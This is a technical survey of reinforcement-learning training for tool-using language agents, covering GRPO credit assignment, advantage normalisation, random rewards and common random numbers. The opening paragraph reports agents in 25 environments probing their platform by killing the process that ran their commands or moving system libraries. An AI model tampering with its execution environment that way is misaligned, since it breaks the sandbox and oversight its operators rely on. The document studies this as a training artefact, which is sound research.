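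Some sessions crash because of what the agent did rather than bad luck. In 25 environments, Zarov and colleagues observed agents probing the platform itself, for example by killing the process that executed their commands or by moving system libraries. Each of these actions ended the agent's session. A zero is a reasonable grade for that, so a developer can't tell from the crash alone whether to excuse the rollout.

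### How a failed rollout spreads blame over its tool calls

Training penalizes some behavior because it tends to occur in rollouts that are already going badly. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines this for agents that write Python code to solve mathematics problems. The trainer, a multi-turn version of GRPO, computes the group's mean and standard deviation by counting each rollout's reward once per *turn*, a stretch of text the model writes between tool outputs. It then gives every token in the rollout the same advantage $A_i$.

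Write $m_i$ for the number of tokens in rollout i that form tool calls, N for all tokens the model wrote in the group, M for the number of turns and σ for the standard deviation over turns. The total credit on tool calls is

$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i A_i = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\left(\bar m^{+} - \bar m^{-}\right)$$

where $\bar m^{+}$ and $\bar m^{-}$ are the numbers of tool tokens per turn in correct and incorrect rollouts. The second equality holds because the advantages, counted once per turn, add up to zero. Tool tokens spread evenly over the turns would therefore also get a total of zero. $C_{\text{tool}}$ is negative exactly when incorrect rollouts contain more tool tokens per turn.

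This can happen even if most rollouts succeed. Suppose that in a group of eight, six correct rollouts each make one 60-token call and then answer, taking two turns, while two incorrect rollouts each make three such calls and then answer, taking four turns. Correct rollouts then account for 12 of the 20 turns, so their advantage is +0.816 and that of the incorrect ones is −1.225. The correct rollouts contain 360 tool tokens in total, as do the incorrect ones. The advantages summed over all tool tokens are therefore 360 × (0.816 − 1.225) = −147, which means tool calls are penalized on balance.

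The paper tracks this quantity over 500 training steps of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model. Validation accuracy rose to 38.95% at step 200, then fell to 26.64% at step 500, below the 35% of a reference model trained without tools.

| Average over the period | Steps 1–200 | Steps 201–500 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that use a tool | 67.8% | 72.1% |
| Calls that execute successfully | 69.4% | 48.4% |
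| Calls per correct rollout | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Calls per incorrect rollout | 1.13 | 2.03 |
| Tool tokens per turn, correct minus incorrect | −24 | −122 |

The agent didn't learn to avoid its tool. It used the tool about as often as before, but more of its calls failed.

Retries account for part of the imbalance. At step 500, the model made another call after 89.4% of failed first calls and 11.9% of successful ones. It wrote a median of 2,048 further tokens after a failed first call, compared with 107 after a successful one. If the final answer is wrong, all of this text gets the negative advantage, including any retry that worked. Retries were also more common in incorrect rollouts for all four models tested on mathematics, and in coding and online shopping tasks.

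Long rollouts also weigh more in the update because the trainer averages over all tokens in a batch. A rollout with ten times as many tokens has ten times the weight. In the paper's comparison with equal weight for every rollout, weighting by length turned the tool credit from positive to negative in 368 of 500 batches (73.6%) and from negative to positive in only five. The share of batches with negative credit rose from 8.2% to 80.8%.

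This comparison doesn't show that weighting by length is the mistake. A rollout's score is a sum over all its tokens, so the policy gradient has more terms for longer rollouts, and Dr. GRPO removed GRPO's division by length for that reason. Negative credit also doesn't prove that the average update discourages calls. After a failed call, the rollout's prospects are worse than the group average, so whatever the model writes next tends to get negative credit. If that credit is equal for every possible continuation, it cancels over many samples, as a baseline does, though not always exactly in a trainer that divides by the standard deviation. But a single update lowers the probability only of the continuation the model wrote, which may have been a sensible retry.

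The timing is suggestive but not conclusive. Incorrect rollouts already had more tool tokens per turn in 173 of the first 200 batches, while accuracy was still rising. Accuracy fell when the gap in tool tokens grew fivefold, but the fall in accuracy could also have widened the gap.

The paper's remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), makes three corrections.

- *Advantage Projection* calculates the mean advantage of all tool-call tokens in a group. If the mean is negative, it adds the same amount to each of them to bring the mean to zero. In the example above the amount is 147/720 = 0.20, which changes the two advantages to +1.02 and −1.02.
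- *Decision Contrast* compares the average reward of rollouts that used a tool with that of rollouts that answered directly. It adds the difference to the tokens that open a tool call and subtracts it from those that open a direct answer. The difference shrinks when either kind of rollout is rare in the group.
- *Supervised Replay* stores tool calls from correct rollouts and trains the model to reproduce them in their original contexts.

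TACA raised average accuracy on six mathematics and reasoning benchmarks from 28.6% to 33.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.9% to 43.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's average unit-test score on coding tasks rose from 42.0 to 53.7, and its success rate in the shopping environment rose from 56.8% to 67.2%. Removing any one of the three parts lowered the mathematics average by 2.7 to 3.0 points. These experiments are better evidence that the corrections work than that the explanation is right, since replaying good calls might help whatever caused the decline. The paper leaves variation between training seeds to future work.

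Most failed calls here presumably come from the model's own faulty code, which a Python interpreter rejects every time. The experiment therefore shows how blame for a failure spreads through a rollout, but not the effect of hidden randomness. With unreliable tools, Decision Contrast could even strengthen the bias, because the rewards it compares would already include the losses from tool faults. It would favor direct answers whenever those faults made the average reward lower for using tools than for answering directly.

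### Credit for the mistakes in a successful rollout

Xu and colleagues designed CLEANER to prevent the opposite error, in which a faulty call gets credit because the rollout succeeds. When the model's code fails, the system shows it the error and allows up to three attempts at a correction. If one works, the system replaces the failed call with the corrected code, as if the model had got it right the first time. It keeps the original reasoning if the two pieces of code are similar, but if they differ a lot, it substitutes the reasoning written with the correction. Because the model didn't write the corrected code in this cleaned context, the trainer recomputes the code's probability given that context.

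After 250 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 67.1% on AIME 2025. The same training without the replacement gave 66.7% and 59.4%. Those scores used the correction mechanism during the test as well. Without it, the cleaned model scored 72.1% and 64.6%, so most of the improvement came from training. The gain also depended on the learning rate. At half the rate, the baseline scored 66.9% and 63.3% and CLEANER scored 70.8% and 64.2%, a difference of less than one point on AIME 2025.

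In another run, Xu and colleagues switched the method on at step 200 of the baseline's training, when rollouts averaged 0.6 faulty calls. Faulty calls became rarer and accuracy rose by 5.2 and 1.0 points, but the model did not catch up with one trained on cleaned rollouts from the start. Using the discarded calls as negative examples brought no improvement.

Cleaning removes the record of recovery along with the error. For a 7-billion-parameter model, CLEANER cleaned only 70% of rollouts and left the rest unchanged so that the model would keep its ability to debug. Losing the record of recovery matters more when the environment causes the failure. If a request times out and the same request works a moment later, CLEANER would delete the first call. The policy would then train on a world where tools always work, and would get no practice at the retry that made thoroughness worthwhile in the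 table above.

### Agents that stop calling tools, give up or retry badly

In several training runs, agents have stopped using their tools, though a fault wasn't always the cause. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, trained a visual agent that could zoom in on parts of an image to answer questions about spatial relations. The share of rollouts that used the tool fell from about 20% to near 2% by step 80, while accuracy rose to 59.2%. An agent trained and tested without the tool reached 58.1%, so the first agent lost little accuracy on this task by giving up the tool.

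Kim and colleagues considered a bias like the one in the thorough-and-hasty example. Rollouts with tools are longer and more often exceed the limit on turns. Scoring rollouts that exceed the limit as failures would therefore penalize tool use, so they left those rollouts out of the advantage calculation. The agent abandoned the tool anyway. They suspect that direct answers are easier to optimize, but they don't claim to have established the cause.

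Explicitly rewarding agents for making fewer calls can have a more extreme effect. *CARE-PO* (2026) tested OTC-PO, a method that does this. With a 27-billion-parameter model, calls fell to 0.01 per rollout after step 300. Models with 9 and 4 billion parameters did not collapse this way. Faults also discourage calls, but OTC-PO does so explicitly in the reward, where a developer can see and change it.

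Tool use can also change even when calls carry no penalty. *PRIOR* (2026) trained three versions of a model on demonstrations with few, some or many tool calls, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each. The three versions reached about the same training accuracy but used tools at very different rates. A drop in tool use is therefore weak evidence that an environment is faulty. An experiment that varied only the fault rate and tracked the number of calls would provide stronger evidence, but none of these studies did that.

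*AgentRobustBench* (2026) classifies what agents do after a temporary tool error. An agent trained without faults failed in 808 such cases. In 47% of them it gave up and wrote only text, often telling the user that the tool had failed and to try again later. In the other 53% it made a wrong call, typically to the same tool with slightly changed arguments, although the original ones were correct. Training with varied faults reduced the total to 702 failures. The agent gave up in 34% of these, or about 240 times instead of 380, but its wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462.

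## What dividing by the group's spread does to chance outcomes

The hasty agent learned from an accurate gradient of a bad objective. Standard GRPO adds a separate error when it divides by the group's standard deviation, because it calculates that divisor from the same rewards it rescales. Chance that affects the rewards therefore affects the divisor too, so good and bad luck can get different weights in the update.

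### Overconfident forecasts

The clearest demonstration comes from a task with random outcomes. Bereket and Leskovec trained models to state the probability that the answer to a question would be yes. The training data contained one recorded answer per question and no true probabilities. If a model stated a probability $\hat p$, its reward was $\log \hat p$ when the recorded answer was yes and $\log(1-\hat p)$ when it was no. The expected reward is highest when the model states the true probability.

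The synthetic data had 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of yes answers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A table of adjustable parameters stood in for the language model and picked one of 99 tokens, from 1% to 99%, for each category. After training with GRPO, it answered 1% for every category with a true rate below one half and 99% for every category above. PPO, RLOO and GRPO without dividing by the group's spread all learned rates close to the true ones.

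Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on results from a CRISPR screen, an experiment that turns down individual genes in cells. Each prompt named the targeted gene and 15 marker genes that described a trait of the cell, and the model estimated how likely it was that turning down the targeted gene would strongly affect that trait. They tested the model on target genes absent from training.

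| Method | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, CRISPR | Ranking, synthetic | Ranking, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequency of yes, over ten bins of predictions. A calibration error of 0.239 is about what total overconfidence would produce. Categories with a rate below one half have an average rate of 0.25, so a model that answers 0.01 for all of them is off by 0.24. The ranking column gives the chance that a random yes case received a higher prediction than a random no case.

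All four methods were about equally accurate at predicting which side of 50% the answer would fall on (75% on the synthetic data, 67–68% on the CRISPR data), so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. The size of the CRISPR gap depends partly on when training stopped, because GRPO's validation reward began to fall early but the comparison uses the late checkpoint that suited the other methods. The synthetic result is more robust. It hardly changed between one and ten updates per batch, or with very tight clipping, which leaves dividing by the group's spread as the cause.

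### How each group becomes a vote

Suppose the true probability of yes is 0.7 and a group contains two predictions. The table shows the higher prediction's reward minus the lower one's.

| Predictions | After a yes (70%) | After a no (30%) | Average | Average standardized advantage of the higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% and 72% | +0.057 | −0.134 | 0.00 | +0.40 |
| 90% and 94% | +0.043 | −0.511 | −0.12 | +0.40 |

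The raw rewards work as intended. Near the true value, the two predictions earn about the same on average, and at 90%, the rare but heavy losses when the outcome is no push the model's predictions back down. Standardizing removes the difference between heavy and light losses. In a group of two, the better prediction always gets +1 and the worse one −1. The higher prediction is the better one 70% of the time, so it averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 in both rows.

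The same holds for larger groups whose predictions lie close together. Write $\hat p_i = m + \delta_i$, where m is the group's mean prediction and the small deviations $\delta_i$ have standard deviation $s_\delta$. To first order, the mean-centered advantage is $\delta_i/m$ after a yes and $-\delta_i/(1-m)$ after a no. Averaging over the outcome with probability p of yes gives

$$\delta_i\left(\frac{p}{m} - \frac{1-p}{1-m}\right) = \delta_i\,\frac{p-m}{m(1-m)},$$

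which vanishes at m = p and changes sign there. The standard deviation of the rewards is $s_\delta/m$ after a yes and $s_\delta/(1-m)$ after a no. Dividing by it cancels m from both cases, and the average standardized advantage is

$$p\,\frac{\delta_i}{s_\delta} - (1-p)\,\frac{\delta_i}{s_\delta} = (2p-1)\,\frac{\delta_i}{s_\delta}.$$

This push has the same direction whatever the current predictions are. If yes is the more likely answer, training raises the prediction until it reaches the highest available token.

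Bereket and Leskovec give a more general approximation, in which the division weights the yes and no parts of the true advantage differently. As predictions rise above one half, rewards spread out more after a no than after a yes, so the penalty for overconfidence gets the smaller weight. They calculated a similar pattern for a squared-error reward but did not prove it in general. When predictions are close together, the first-order argument also covers the squared-error reward, because it requires only a smooth reward that rises with $\hat p$ after a yes and falls with it after a no.

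The trainer scores all predictions in a group against the same recorded answer. In earlier terms, the answer is the schedule and these are paired rollouts. If each rollout instead had its own answer, drawn independently with the same probability, most groups would contain both answers. At m = 0.7 the rewards for yes and no differ by log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, far more than the few hundredths that separate neighboring predictions. The spread would therefore come mainly from the mix of answers, and in a large group no single prediction would change it much. Dividing by a nearly constant number doesn't move the point where the push vanishes, so predictions would settle near p again.

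In small groups, separate answers would remove only part of the bias. The probability that all G answers agree is $p^G + (1-p)^G$, and groups where they agree still act as votes. These groups contribute a push of $p^G - (1-p)^G$ instead of 2p − 1. For p = 0.7, that is 0.06 in groups of eight and 0.23 in groups of four, the size used in the CRISPR experiment, compared with 0.40 for a shared answer. Separate answers would also make each advantage depend mostly on which answer the rollout drew.

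Agents that never state a probability can run into the same problem if their rewards give partial credit. Suppose half the rollouts in each paired group follow the thorough strategy and half the hasty one, and a grader awards the success rates directly as scores. When all calls work, thorough rollouts score 0.8 and hasty ones 0.7. When a later call fails, thorough rollouts score 0 and hasty ones still score 0.7. The hasty strategy averages 0.099 more. But the standardized advantages are +1 for the higher-scoring strategy and −1 for the other, whether the gap is 0.1 or 0.7. Since the thorough strategy scores higher in 67% of groups and lower in 24%, training would favor it despite its lower average reward. A developer with reliable tools might welcome that result, even though it would be accidental.

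Policies can also become too concentrated for reasons unrelated to the division. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of human answers to survey questions, using a reward that penalized a rollout for matching the answers of others in its group. With groups of two, the model collapsed onto the majority answer. Its squared error against the human distribution rose from 0.20 to 0.49 without the division and to 0.51 with it. Each rollout in this task affects the others' rewards, so the group mean is no longer an independent baseline, and removing the division doesn't help.

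### Rewards of 0 and 1

Dividing by the group's spread does less damage when rewards are binary, because sampling from the policy still makes rewards vary within most groups. In the thorough-and-hasty example with binary rewards and large groups, the hasty strategy's average lead is 0.20 group standard deviations with independent rollouts and 0.19 with paired ones.

For a prompt with success probability p, the standard deviation of a large group approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The expected update is then

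$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big),$$

so GRPO climbs the arcsine of the square root of the success rate instead of the success rate itself. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this limit together with a formula for finite groups. They fix the number of successful siblings, so that a rollout's advantage takes one value if it succeeds and a lower one if it fails. The average update is therefore always a positive multiple of ∇p. Without the division that multiple is (G−1)/G at every success rate, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) works out, and the objective is the plain mean success rate.

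For one prompt with independent rollouts, dividing thus changes the length of the average update but not its direction. The weights begin to matter when training has to trade one prompt against another. Paired rollouts extend this to schedules, since each schedule has its own groups and its own standard deviation. In large groups the two designs climb different functions:

$$\text{independent: } 2\arcsin\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\omega[m(\omega)]} \qquad\qquad \text{paired: } \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[2\arcsin\sqrt{m(\omega)}\big]$$

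Here m(ω) is again the success rate under schedule ω. In the running example, independent rollouts succeed 60% of the time overall, so the gradients of the mild and harsh success rates both get the weight $1/\sqrt{0.24} = 2.04$. With paired rollouts, the weights are $1/\sqrt{0.09} = 3.33$ for the mild schedule and $1/\sqrt{0.21} = 2.18$ for the harsh schedule.

Small groups reduce this difference. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, with binary rewards, the update from one group equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between the mean score of its successes and that of its failures. Averaging over all possible groups of eight gives the following weights.

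| Advantage and design | Weight on mild | Weight on harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Standardized, large groups, independent | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Standardized, large groups, paired | 3.33 | 2.18 |
| Standardized, groups of eight, independent | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Standardized, groups of eight, paired | 2.33 | 1.96 |
| Mean-centered, groups of eight, either design | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Suppose a change in behavior gains 1.3 points of success under harsh conditions for every point it loses under mild ones. Training on independent rollouts reinforces the change, because it raises the overall success rate. Training on paired rollouts in large groups discourages it, because the gain would have to exceed 3.33/2.18 = 1.53 points. In paired groups of eight, the gain only has to exceed 1.19 points, so training reinforces the change.

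Sakib notes that pairing can change the expected standardized update, and gives a small calculated example where the paired and independent designs differ only in the third decimal place. Because Sakib's trainer standardizes, the two agents were trained on slightly different objectives as well as with different amounts of noise.

### What speaks for dividing

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer either the arcsine or the plain success rate. A sufficiently flexible policy that answers every question correctly maximizes both, and they liken the choice to picking between two standard loss functions in classification. This argument is weaker when some failures are beyond the policy's control. If an outage makes a task impossible under some schedules, no policy reaches 100%, and the weights can still affect which compromise training reaches.

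Bay and Yearick make a stronger case for the division. A mean-centered update is proportional to the variance of the group's rewards, so it becomes very small for prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves. Dividing makes the update proportional to the standard deviation, which shrinks more slowly. For Big-Math, which has 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, they calculate that the division raises the share of the gradient from prompts at these extremes from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulated training run with 6,000 prompts, each reduced to a single success probability, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, where Dr. GRPO stalled. The simulation leaves out how learning on one prompt affects another, which may matter a great deal in a real model.

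The benefit is also smaller in small groups. In groups of eight without the division, the push on the log-odds for a prompt with a 5% success rate is 19% as large as for a prompt with a 50% success rate. Dividing by the spread raises this only to 25%, because most groups for the harder prompt contain no successes and so have no differences in reward to rescale.

Dividing also keeps the scale of updates steady. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ is the variance-stabilizing transform for success rates, which gives estimates of high, low and middling rates roughly equal variance. So a learning rate that suits one prompt is more likely to suit the others.

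The extra weight is less desirable when the differences in reward came from luck. In a group of eight with a single failure, the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it triples the advantages, whereas in an evenly split group it only doubles them. The single failure may be an instructive mistake, but it may also be a grading error that makes an all-correct group look mixed.

### Discarding groups with equal rewards

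Groups whose rollouts all get the same reward provide no learning signal, and they are common. Bay and Yearick estimate that they would make up 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math. Sharing a schedule produces more of them, because a bad outage can make every rollout fail. In the running example, 24% of paired groups of eight have equal rewards, compared with 1.7% of independent groups. In Sakib's runs with tool faults, the shares were 52–54% for paired groups and about 13% for independent ones.

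Some trainers discard groups whose rewards are all the same, which changes the statistics of those that remain. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the effect for binary rewards. If a prompt has a 90% success rate, 43% of its groups of eight contain only successes. The average success rate in the remaining groups is only 82%, so the group mean is too low a baseline and the advantages are too high by 0.076 on average. Yang and colleagues prove that the error is positive for every prompt with a success rate above 50% and negative for every prompt below that. They also show that standardizing doesn't remove the bias for successful rollouts. Over all groups, including the constant ones, the error in the mean-centered advantage averages zero.

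Groups with constant rewards add nothing to the update, so whether dropping them hurts training depends on how the trainer replaces them. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, samples extra prompts and keeps the groups with mixed rewards. If mixed groups enter the batch in proportion to how often they occur, the average update grows by a common factor and keeps its direction. But if a trainer resamples the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, the prompt's weight is multiplied by one over the probability of a mixed group. For groups of eight, that factor is 1.8 at 90% success and 13 at 99%. With paired rollouts, resampling under the same schedule would multiply the weight of the mild schedule by 1.76 and that of the harsh one by only 1.06.

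Yang and colleagues also conclude that failures on easy prompts get too little blame and successes on hard prompts too little credit. In the 90% example, the average failure gets an advantage of −0.79, when the exact value is −0.90. Nearly all of this shortfall comes from the factor of 7/8 that mean-centering applies to every prompt, which leave-one-out advantages don't have. Their remedy uses an estimate of each prompt's difficulty to adjust the advantages, which strengthens the signal from hard prompts. It improved results on five mathematics benchmarks, but giving hard prompts more weight also changes the objective, so the improvement is weak evidence that the bias had hurt training.

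### Training on random rewards

Rewards that ignore the text seem to offer a clean test of these estimators, because the true gradient is zero. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with the coin-flip rewards that Chen and colleagues later used. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Reward probabilities of 0.001, 0.3 and 0.7 also produced large gains, while a probability of zero changed nothing. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse.

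The model often reasoned in Python code that it could not run. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and those answers were correct more often than the others. Under random rewards, the share rose to as much as 95.6%. Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping. With a limit of 20%, a token at a probability of 0.8 can gain 0.16 in one update, but a token at 0.01 can gain only 0.002, so random rewards could strengthen whatever the model already tended to do. When they disabled clipping in three ways, they found no robust improvement, although performance in single runs still rose or fell by chance. They left the mechanism open in their first abstract and named clipping bias in the 2026 revision.

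Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Without clipping, the accuracy of a Llama model distilled from a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150. Chen and colleagues propose that strong models lose less when rewards are wrong because most of their responses are correct.

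Memorized test problems may explain part of the gain from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem, reconstructed 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama3.1-8B reconstructed 3.8%. The gain also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems are newer than the Qwen model.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared algorithms using random rewards. With a Qwen2.5 mathematics model of the same size, performance stayed flat under RLOO and under REBEL, a method that uses regression to fit changes in the policy to differences in reward. Performance changed considerably under PPO and GRPO, and GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a toy problem with two equally good actions, GRPO drifted towards the action that was more likely at the start, but plain REINFORCE did not. The researchers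 attribute these results to heuristics such as clipping and normalization, but do not separate the effects of the two.

Normalization alone cannot cause a systematic drift here. If rewards are independent of the text, so are the standardized advantages, and the average update factors into

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i S_i] = \mathbb{E}[A_i]\,\mathbb{E}[S_i] = 0.$$

Chen and colleagues also prove that the advantages are symmetric around zero when the rewards are fair coin flips. Dividing by the group's standard deviation still makes the random steps larger, because the standard deviation of fair coin flips is about one half. GRPO's advantages are therefore roughly twice as large as RLOO's, and random updates move the policy further at the same learning rate. That would be consistent with a model improving with one seed and declining with another. The drift towards the more likely action needs a different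 cause, such as clipping or repeated updates on one batch.

Because a coin-flip reward has the same spread whatever the model writes, random rewards cannot reveal the bias that Bereket and Leskovec found. In their task, the reward depended on both the recorded answer and the model's prediction, so the divisor changed with the outcome in a way that favored some predictions over others.

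## Common random numbers: the simulation method and how draws are matched

The advantage formulas so far are applied to whatever schedules were drawn. A trainer that controls its environment can also choose how to draw them, and in paired rollouts it uses the same schedule for the whole group. Engineers have long done something similar when comparing two designs by simulation. If one warehouse layout is simulated on a busy day and the other on a quiet one, part of the difference between their results is luck. Engineers therefore use a method called *common random numbers*, in which they simulate both layouts with the same random draws, so that the same orders arrive at the same times.

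### How shared draws cancel

Suppose half of all days are quiet and half are busy. With the old layout, an order takes 10 minutes on a quiet day and 30 on a busy one. With the new layout, it takes 8 and 26, so the new layout is faster by 3 minutes on average. But if each layout is tested on a separately drawn day, the old one can appear 16 minutes faster because it was tested on a quiet day and the new one on a busy day.

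Write X and Y for the two results. The deviation of X − Y from its mean is the deviation of X minus the deviation of Y. Squaring this and averaging gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y),$$

where the covariance is the average product of the two deviations. Here Var(X) is 10² = 100 and Var(Y) is 9² = 81. If the days are drawn separately, the covariance is zero and the difference has a variance of 181. On a shared day, X and Y are always both below their means or both above, so the covariance is 10 × 9 = 90 and the variance drops to 1. One comparison on a shared day is thus as precise as the average of 181 comparisons on separate days. Var(X) and Var(Y) stay the same, because each layout still gets quiet and busy days equally often.

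Paired rollouts gain much less, because their policy sampling stays independent. In the running example, each reward has a variance of 0.24, and two rollouts with the same schedule have a covariance of 0.09, which is σ²_env. The difference between their rewards has a variance of 0.48 with separate schedules and 0.30 with a shared one. Sakib proves that the shared-schedule variance is always 1 − λ times the separate-schedule variance, here 0.625 times. With separate schedules, it would take 1.6 times as many pairs to measure a reward difference equally well.

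### When a benefit is certain

Sakib traces the technique to a 1953 paper by Kahn and Marshall on Monte Carlo computations, which estimate a quantity by random sampling. Practitioners adopted it widely, but for decades they could prove a benefit only for a narrow class of systems. *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers* (Glasserman and Yao, 1992) extended that class.

Their main condition is that both systems respond to each random number in the same direction. If raising any of the draws can only raise X or leave it unchanged, and the same holds for Y, the covariance cannot be negative. A queue with one server is a good example. Customer n leaves at time

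$$D_n = s_n + \max(A_n, D_{n-1}),$$

where $s_n$ is the service time and $A_n$ the arrival time. A sum or a maximum never falls when one of its inputs rises, so slower service or later arrivals can only delay departures, in either design. The simulator must also turn larger random numbers into longer times. For systems of this kind, Glasserman and Yao prove that no other way of linking each draw to its counterpart gives a lower variance, and that includes drawing them independently.

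The proof covers systems in which no event cancels another pending event and the order of past events doesn't affect what can happen next. The paper's practical advice is to look at what happens when events change order. The proof doesn't cover tool-using agents, because an agent that reads a record before changing it may act differently from one that reads it afterwards.

### When sharing makes the comparison worse

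Wright and Ramsay (1979), in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, found a typical inventory model in which shared draws made the covariance negative and so increased the variance of the estimated difference. This can happen in a hypothetical shop where daily demand is 10 or 20 units with equal probability. One policy stocks 20 units and loses a dollar on each unsold unit, and the other stocks 10 and loses a dollar for each customer it turns away, so the first loses money only when demand is 10 and the second only when demand is 20.

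| Demand | Loss with 20 in stock | Loss with 10 in stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 |

Each loss has a variance of 25, and the covariance on a shared day is −25. The difference therefore has a variance of 100 with shared demand and 50 with separate demand.

Sharing a schedule can't increase the variance of the difference between two rollouts from the same policy, because their covariance is the variance of the success rate across schedules, which is never negative. It can increase the variance of a comparison between two strategies within a group, since a schedule that hurts one strategy could help the other.

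In more complex simulations, the effect of common random numbers is hard to predict. Adewunmi and Aickelin (2013), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques*, tried three techniques on models of a factory, a call center and a distribution warehouse. Control variates, which correct a result using a related quantity with a known mean, reduced the variance in all three models, but common random numbers did not. They add that the only way to measure the benefit of shared draws is to repeat the simulation without them. For rollouts, Sakib's table of schedules and samples already contains pairs with and without shared draws, so it can show the benefit for reward differences without a second set of runs.

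### A noisier average

Shared draws make differences more precise but averages less precise. The variance of a group's mean reward contains G variances and G(G−1) covariances. With a shared schedule, each covariance is λ times the variance σ² of one reward, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar R) = \frac{\sigma^2}{G}\,\big(1 + (G-1)\lambda\big).$$

For estimating the policy's overall success rate, the group is therefore worth only

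$$G_{\text{eff}} = \frac{G}{1 + (G-1)\lambda}$$

independent rollouts. In the running example, eight paired rollouts are worth 8/3.625 ≈ 2.2. Larger groups help little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/λ, or 2.7. Even a huge group only shows the success rate under one schedule, which is either 0.9 or 0.3.

The advantage calculation subtracts the group's mean, so it doesn't require an accurate estimate of the overall success rate. But a trainer may also use that mean to judge how hard a prompt is. If it drops a prompt when all eight rollouts fail, it drops the example prompt in 0.07% of groups with separate schedules. Pairing the rollouts raises this to 2.9%, almost always because the schedule was harsh. Pairing also reduces the number of conditions covered per training step. Sakib's batches of 24 groups contain 24 schedules when the rollouts are paired and 192 when they are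 independent.

### Why one seed is not enough

Starting each rollout with the same seed does not guarantee that the rollouts share a schedule. The seed determines the whole sequence of numbers that a random number generator will produce, but the simulator takes the next number whenever it needs one, so two rollouts may use the same number for different purposes.

Suppose a call fails when its draw is below 0.25, and the seed produces the draws 0.62, 0.11, 0.85 and 0.47. Rollout A looks up an order and changes its address. Rollout B looks up the customer first, then does the same.

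| Draw | Rollout A | Rollout B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | Look up order: works | Look up customer: works |
| 0.11 | Change address: fails | Look up order: fails |
| 0.85 | Change address again: works | Look up order again: works |
| 0.47 | Check order: works | Change address: works |

One extra call shifted every later draw, so the address change fails only in A and the first order lookup fails only in B, although both rollouts started from the same seed. Because rollouts of one prompt usually diverge early, most of their calls would be mismatched this way.

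Sakib's first simulator had this defect because it assigned faults by each call's position in the rollout. Its measured luck share was 0.03, about the size of the estimator's bias, compared with 0.33 to 0.38 in the final version. Later versions also added outages and replaced diagnostic tasks that were too easy, so better matching explains only part of the increase.

Simulation experts call the matching of draws *synchronization*. Glasserman and Yao show why it matters most when comparing similar systems. If each draw serves the same purpose in both systems, the variance of their difference shrinks to zero as the systems become more alike, whereas mismatched draws leave some variance even when the systems are nearly identical.

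A partial remedy is to give each kind of event its own stream of random numbers, for example one for lookups and another for address changes. An extra lookup then no longer shifts the draws for address changes, but it still shifts the draws for later lookups. Wright and Ramsay found that separate streams usually gave the largest reduction in variance.

### Attaching draws to events

Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, remove the dependence on order altogether. Their simulator computes each draw from the seed and an *event key*, a label for the event that needs it:

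$$u_e = g(\text{seed}, \text{key}_e)$$

The function g is a hash, which maps its inputs to a number that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs. A new seed gives every event a new draw. In the example, the key could consist of the tool, the resource and a count of repeated requests.

| Event key | Draw | Rollout A | Rollout B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer lookup, customer 7, first | 0.71 | Not used | Works |
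| Order lookup, order 31, first | 0.38 | Works | Works |
| Address change, order 31, first | 0.09 | Fails | Fails |
| Address change, order 31, second | 0.55 | Works | Works |

B's extra lookup has its own draw and no longer affects anything else.

Buffalo and colleagues developed the method for epidemic models. In their example, vaccinating one person prevents an infection, so the simulator skips the draw for that person's incubation period. This shifts the stream, and an unrelated person gets a different draw and may fall ill or stay healthy as a result. They suggest a simple check using a placebo vaccine that consumes extra draws but has no other effect. If the results change, the draws are not properly matched. A developer could test a tool environment the same way by inserting a harmless extra call.

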